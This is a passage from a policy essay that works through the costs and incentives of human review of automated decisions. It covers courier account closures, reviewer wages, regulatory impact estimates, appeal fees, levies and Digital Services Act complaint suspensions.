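The case for it depends on the odds. Let p be the chance that the closure was wrong, l the courier's daily loss while the account is closed, and h the daily cost of having a cheat back on the app. Reopening the account during the review does more good than harm if

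p × l > (1 − p) × h, or equivalently h < p × l / (1 − p)

| Chance that the closure was wrong | Reopen if a cheat would cost less than |
|---|---|
| 20% | £15 a day |
| 50% | £60 a day |
| 80% | £240 a day |

These figures are based on an honest courier losing £60 a day. In the earlier calculation, reinstating a cheat cost £1,000, or £20 per working day over ten weeks. On those numbers the platform should not reopen every challenged account, since only one closure in five was wrong. It should reopen Nadia's if her evidence of poor phone coverage raises the chance that she is honest to one in two. Checking that evidence would take a few minutes, and the full review could follow.

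The platform could also grant partial relief by letting her work but withholding time-based pay on deliveries that run far over the estimate. This would reduce what a cheat could gain, and so lower the odds she needs to get relief.

Cheats might challenge every closure to gain a few more weeks, and a small rise in challenges can lengthen the queue a great deal. But a platform has a strong reason to decide quickly when delay costs it money, which it lacks when only the courier is losing money. It could limit abuse by requiring some specific evidence first and refusing relief to anyone who had recently lost a challenge. It could also promise to reopen the account if it missed its own target, which would give it another reason to answer on time.

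Interim relief would be wrong where a mistake could injure someone. For example, a platform cannot send a courier accused of assaulting a customer back to people's doors while it investigates. But the courier may be innocent, and only a quick, careful answer can help them, so the case belongs in the fastest class however bad the accusation looks.

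## What a real review costs and who pays

A quick and careful answer takes up a reviewer's time, and the organisation that made the decision usually pays for it. In the simplest model,

annual cost of reviews = N × r × (m / 60) × w

N is the number of decisions in a year, r is the challenge rate, m is the average minutes per review and w is the hourly cost of a reviewer's time.

Suppose a company makes a million automated decisions a year, people challenge 2% of them, and a reviewer costs $45 an hour. If each review takes 40 minutes, the 20,000 reviews cost $30 each and $600,000 a year in total, or 60 cents per automated decision. If each takes two minutes, they cost $30,000 a year, or 3 cents per automated decision.

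The longer reviews should also correct more mistakes. If reviewers reverse 30% of challenged decisions when they have 40 minutes and 5% when they have two, the company pays $570,000 more for 5,000 more reversals, or $114 each. That is a small amount to spend when a courier would otherwise lose ten weeks' pay, but a lot to restore a missing holiday video.

### Which assumptions matter most

The budget depends largely on the share of decisions people challenge. People appeal about 3.5% of Anthropic's bans and 11.5% of Medicare Advantage insurers' treatment refusals, so the table includes both rates.

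| Challenge rate | Challenges | Cost at 40 minutes each | Cost at 2 minutes each | Cost per extra reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | $150,000 | $7,500 | $114 |
| 2% | 20,000 | $600,000 | $30,000 | $114 |
| 3.5% | 35,000 | $1.05 million | $52,500 | $114 |
| 11.5% | 115,000 | $3.45 million | $172,500 | $114 |

Anthropic's and the insurers' appeal rates are shares of unfavourable decisions only. The insurers refuse 7.7% of requests and people appeal 11.5% of those refusals, which is about 0.9% of all the insurers' decisions. A manager who applied the 11.5% to every decision would budget for 13 times as many reviews as needed.

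The cost per extra reversal stays at $114 only if new challenges are as likely to be justified as the current ones. If the challenge rate doubled to 4% and none of the added challenges were justified, reviewers would spend twice as long finding the same mistakes, and each extra reversal would cost $228.

Some reversals are also wrong. If only half of the extra 5,000 are right, each real correction costs $228, and the wrong ones do harm of their own. Let q be the share of the extra reversals that are right. As before, L is the person's loss from a wrong decision and H the harm from each wrong reversal. The longer reviews are worth the money if

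q × L − (1 − q) × H > $114

With H at $1,000, the table shows how large q has to be.

| Person's loss from a wrong decision | Share of extra reversals that must be right, at $45 an hour | The same, at $90 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 28% | 31% |
| $1,000 | 56% | 61% |
| $500 | 74% | 82% |
| $100 | Never worth it | Never worth it |

When a courier stands to lose $3,000, doubling reviewers' pay hardly changes whether a review is worth its cost. The size of her potential loss and how often reviewers are right matter far more. A finance manager may still focus on the challenge rate and the minutes per case, because the bill grows with both.

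### The rest of the bill

A company that wants its reviews to be reliable needs more than the reviewers' 40 minutes. It needs spare staff for surges, a written record of each case and regular checks on quality, and it has to train everyone involved. These are plausible amounts for the company in the example:

| Item | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| 20,000 reviews of 40 minutes | $600,000 |
| Spare capacity of one sixth | $100,000 |
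| Five minutes per case to write reasons and keep a record | $75,000 |
| A second, independent review of 200 cases a month | $72,000 |
| A week's training for each of 14 staff | $25,200 |
| Total | $872,200 |

The full cost is about 87 cents per decision, 45% more than the cost of the reviews alone. Including these extras raises the cost of each additional reversal from $114 to $168, assuming a token review has none of them. The 14 staff would each spend six hours a day on this work, 220 days a year.

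The hourly rate depends on who does the review. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) used average Californian wages from early 2023 in its first estimate of what the state's new privacy rules would cost. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), objected that other employment costs, including overtime, add 30% or more to wages. The table adds 30% to wages to account for these costs.

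| Reviewer | Hourly wage | With 30% added | Cost of 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office support worker | $25.91 | $33.68 | $22 |
| Compliance officer | $42.67 | $55.47 | $37 |
| Lawyer | $100.61 | $130.79 | $87 |

Content moderators can cost less. Facebook said in 2019 that its American contractors would have to pay moderators at least $18 an hour, and $22 in the most expensive cities. But if a company relies on California's exception for human appeals, the California Privacy Protection Agency requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the system's output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A company could train an office worker to do this, but it would have to pay for the training and give the worker that authority.

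British public-sector costs are similar. To estimate the cost of changes to birth and death registration, the UK government took registrars' salaries, added national insurance and pensions, and divided the total by 210 working days of seven hours. Counting only days worked builds the cost of paid holidays and sick leave into the hourly rate. The government's central estimate is £31.28 an hour for a registrar and £44.12 for a superintendent, so 40 minutes of their time costs about £21 and £29 respectively.

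### Official estimates

In 2024, the California Privacy Protection Agency estimated that complying with the rules on automated decisions would cost a business between $21,874 and $32,810 in the first year. It assumed four to six hours of work a day for 60 working days, at a software developer's wage of $91.14 an hour. The agency expected later years to cost 15% to 30% as much. It did not price reviews directly or list reviewers' time as a separate item.

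The regulator's first estimate used scenarios of between 13,082 and 52,326 affected businesses. It later narrowed the rules, and its final estimate uses 5,233 businesses and a total cost of $447.7 million over ten years. That averages about $8,600 a year per business, enough for 285 reviews at $30 each if all of it went to reviews. The company in the example needs 20,000 reviews, so the average is almost useless to a firm that makes a million decisions.

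The California Privacy Protection Agency predicts $282 billion in benefits over ten years from its whole package of rules, which covers cybersecurity audits and risk assessments as well as automated decisions. All of that comes from preventing cybercrime, and the agency credits it to the audits and risk assessments alone. It mentions other benefits, such as giving consumers more control over their data, but puts no dollar value on them. The totals therefore include a $448 million cost for the rules on automated decisions but none of their possible benefits.

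The British figures have a similar gap. The UK government estimated the cost of being able to review automated decisions but left it out of the total cost of its 2025 data act. It listed the cost under law-enforcement measures, although it expected businesses to be affected too. The published totals do include a productivity gain of £14.8 million a year from the government's reforms on AI and machine learning, among them the change to Article 22, which makes automation easier.

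The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, estimates that reading the new guidance would cost an organisation £111. About 44,000 British businesses make automated decisions, so the total would be £4.9 million. The assessment lists handling people's requests as a continuing cost but gives no figure for it, though it is probably the larger expense for any business that faces many challenges.

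It does report that the Department for Work and Pensions expects algorithms that detect fraud in Universal Credit, the main British welfare benefit, to save up to £1.6 billion by 2030–31. One per cent of that would pay for more than 750,000 reviews at £21 each, which suggests that reviews might be affordable. But the department should not count money it wrongly withholds as a saving, and it cannot know how much of the £1.6 billion that is without careful reviews.

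### What existing review bodies charge

Some organisations publish a price for reviewing a decision. None of these prices is specific to AI, but they give a rough check on the cost model.

| Review | Price | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Home Office review of a refused immigration application | £80 | The applicant, with a refund if the Home Office finds it made an error |
| Appeals Centre Europe, as announced in 2024 | €95, plus €5 | The platform pays €95; the user pays €5, refundable on winning |
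| Financial Ombudsman Service, 2025 | £650 | The financial firm, win or lose, after three free cases a year |

These three prices may differ from what a review costs. The Home Office could set its fee above or below cost, and Appeals Centre Europe makes most of its decisions by default, without seeing the content. Still, all three prices exceed the $30 in the simple model, partly because they have to cover offices, computer systems and management as well as the reviewer's time. The ombudsman's fee would pay for more than 20 hours of a British registrar's time. That fee is a better guide to the cost of an outside appeal than to the cost of a company's own review, because the ombudsman's staff have to hear both sides and produce a decision that can bind the firm.

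### Why token reviews pay

A company pays for the whole review but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose the company in the example runs a delivery app, and 4,000 of the 5,000 extra reversals are correct. Each honest courier regains $3,000 in earnings and brings the app $200 in commission. The other 1,000 reversals reinstate cheats, who cost the app $1,000 each.

| Effect of 40-minute reviews instead of 2-minute ones | Company | Honest couriers |
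|---|---|---|
| 4,000 honest couriers return | +$800,000 | +$12 million |
| 1,000 cheats return | −$1 million | – |
| Extra reviewing time | −$570,000 | – |
| Total | −$770,000 | +$12 million |

Real reviews do far more good than harm here, but the company is $770,000 better off without them. Its managers could choose token reviews without being cynical, because the company's accounts include reviewers' wages and fraud losses but not a courier's missed rent.

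Cheap reviews also weaken the incentive to repair the system. Suppose one fault, such as the one that affects Nadia, causes 4,000 of the 20,000 challenges. With 40-minute reviews, the company would save $120,000 a year by fixing it. With two-minute reviews, it would save only $6,000, less than many repairs cost. Reviewers who spend only two minutes on a case are also much less likely to notice the fault.

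Fines can change this calculation. If a regulator had a 5% chance each year of catching the company, the fine would have to exceed $15.4 million to make token reviews unprofitable. A fine capped at 4% of turnover could exceed that only for a company with a turnover above $385 million. For smaller companies, regulators would have to inspect more often, for example by planting errors.

Compensation could have a larger effect. If just 257 of the 4,000 honest couriers recovered their $3,000, the company would lose its $770,000 advantage. Few people sue over such sums, so a union that brought the claims together would be a much greater threat to the company.

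Organisations can also save money by involving a person in the original decision. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, points out that the old Article 22 gave British organisations a reason to do so, since its restrictions didn't apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement. The 2025 reform removed most of that incentive, except for decisions based on sensitive data. Companies in California still have a similar incentive, because enough human involvement lets them avoid what the National Law Review calls "burdensome compliance activities".

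The company saves money by having a person check each of its million decisions, instead of properly reviewing challenges, only if that person spends less than 48 seconds on each. Reviewing challenges properly costs $600,000. Checking every decision costs $1.5 million at two minutes each and $125,000 at ten seconds each. A person can rarely weigh a case in under 48 seconds, so regulators could reasonably be suspicious of any company that claims human involvement at that speed.

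### Free challenges, fees and deposits

Challenges are free in most of the systems that give people a right to human review. People can therefore challenge a decision even if they have little money, but those with hopeless cases can do so too, which lengthens the queue for everyone else. The company may recover the cost of reviews through higher prices or lower pay. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, a form that accompanies the rules, lists the initial cost to individuals as "Unknown passed on". At 60 cents per decision, however, even people who never challenge anything would pay little for what amounts to insurance against a wrong decision.

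A refundable deposit is supposed to discourage people who expect to lose. Someone with a chance p of winning something worth G, who forfeits a deposit D on losing, gains on average from a challenge if

p × G > (1 − p) × D

A courier who cheated and has a 5% chance of getting back £3,000 of work will challenge unless the deposit is more than about £158. An honest courier who has just lost her income may not have £158, however strong her case. A £10 deposit would put off a user with an even chance of recovering a video worth £5 to him. The deposit therefore discourages people who have little money or little at stake, and may not stop a cheat who has a lot to gain.

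Britain tried something similar in 2013, when it introduced fees of up to £1,200 for workers who took their employers to an employment tribunal. Claims fell by about two-thirds. If the fees had mainly deterred weak claims, the share that succeeded should have risen, but it did not. The Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017 because they prevented access to justice. Any deposit for challenging an AI decision would probably be much lower, so a £5 charge would have a smaller effect, but there is little reason to think that the remaining cases would be stronger.

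Charging professional representatives is easier to defend, because someone who brings hundreds of cases can judge which are strong and spread the cost of losing. Since April 2025, the Financial Ombudsman Service has charged claims companies and other paid representatives £250 a case beyond a free allowance, and it returns most of the fee if the customer wins. But a fee may lead representatives to refuse small or uncertain cases, which would hurt people who cannot write a challenge themselves. Charities and unions that represent people for free should be exempt.

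### Charging the organisation that decided

Under the Digital Services Act, if an out-of-court dispute body decides for the user, the platform pays all of the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses does not have to pay the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith. A platform that expects to pay €95 each time it loses has some reason to correct mistaken decisions earlier, in its own complaint system.

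Charging companies for wrong decisions works only if someone outside the company decides which decisions were wrong. If a platform had to pay each courier £100 whenever its own reviewer reopened an account, it would save £100 each time the reviewer upheld a closure, which would discourage it from admitting mistakes. Lawmakers could avoid this by basing the charge on decisions by an outside body, or on errors that auditors find in a random sample.

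Charging the organisation whether it wins or loses removes that temptation but creates one to settle unfounded claims. A bank that faces a £650 fee over a £50 dispute will often pay the customer £50, even if the customer is wrong. That may be acceptable for small sums, but it would be worse if a platform reinstated dangerous couriers to avoid a fee. A small firm might also struggle to pay for a burst of unfounded challenges. The ombudsman's three free cases a year help firms that have few disputes.

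An outside body funded by case fees also has an incentive to attract cases. Under the Digital Services Act, users choose which certified body to use, so a body with a reputation for siding with them might get more work. The Act forbids bodies to link their reviewers' pay to the outcome, but users can still choose a body because it tends to rule in their favor.

Reviews can be funded by a levy on every decision, which avoids some of the problems of charging for each appeal. English and Welsh councils outside London fund their parking tribunal through a small charge on each ticket they issue, which was 30p for several years, and motorists appeal for free. A council doesn't save money by discouraging a particular appeal, and it pays less if it issues fewer tickets. But a council that issues mostly bad tickets pays the same per ticket as a careful one. A regulator could put a levy on automated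 decisions and charge a higher rate to organisations that often lose appeals.

### Better reasons

The ICO warns that people given incomplete or unclear information about a decision may use their rights unnecessarily, which creates more work for the organisation. It adds that people who get the right information at the start are more likely to send relevant evidence. For Nadia, a list of the nineteen times would be enough, and the reviewer would know from her reply to open the location data first.

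Suppose better notices persuade a quarter of the 20,000 challengers that the decision was right. If each review takes 40 minutes, the company saves $150,000 a year, so it could spend up to 15 cents per decision on the notices. If the notices also shorten the remaining 15,000 reviews by ten minutes each, it saves another $112,500. If each review takes only two minutes, the same fall in challenges would save just $7,500, so a company that runs token reviews has little financial reason to explain its decisions better.

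A clear explanation may also produce more challenges, which is worthwhile because some people will discover that the company used the wrong data. Managers who judge a notice only by how many people it deters might prefer one that sounds authoritative and reveals little. A better test is whether a larger share of challengers have good cases while at least as many wrong decisions are corrected. Some people cannot easily read written notices, so the company would need to provide translations and a phone line.

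### Suspending people who complain too often

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to stop processing complaints for a reasonable time from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. Platforms must warn the person first and judge each case individually, considering how many complaints were unfounded and what the person intended. The suspension need not affect the person's account.

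Large platforms reported 1,654,304 of these suspensions in the second half of 2025, according to Maynard. YouTube accounted for 1,516,915 of them, or 92%. The platforms suspended only 438 people for unfounded reports about other users' content.

YouTube's suspension figure is hard to reconcile with its other filings. It reported about 7 million complaints in the same period and reversed its decision in 9.6% of them, so about 6.3 million failed. Even if every failed complaint came from someone it suspended, that would be only 4.2 per suspension. If it suspended people after two failed complaints each, their complaints would make up almost half of the failures. YouTube may have a low threshold for "frequently", or the two figures may cover different complaints. Some of the complaints behind the suspensions may date from before July 2025, and YouTube may leave others out of the total. The figures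 may also contain errors, since Trujillo and colleagues found faults in the data of all eight platforms they examined.

A suspension rule is less fair when the reviews behind it are careless. A faulty system might remove an honest user's posts three times, and the user might complain each time. If careful reviewers catch half of such errors, independently each time, there is a 12.5% chance that they reject all three complaints. If token reviewers catch one in fifty, the chance is 94%. The platform may then treat the user as a serial complainer and stop handling their complaints, even though all three were right. Because a system tends to repeat its mistakes, the people most often affected are also the most likely to look like serial complainers.

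A platform could save much of the same money without shutting anyone out completely. It could reject repeated challenges to the same decision unless the person sends new evidence, which a reviewer could check in a minute or two. It could also put people who often complain without success in a slower queue, except when a decision takes away their income. Before suspending anyone, it should have a different reviewer re-examine at least one of the rejected complaints. At 40 minutes and $45 an hour, that would add $30 to the cost of each suspension, or about $46 million for YouTube's 1.5 million suspensions, and less if it suspended fewer people.
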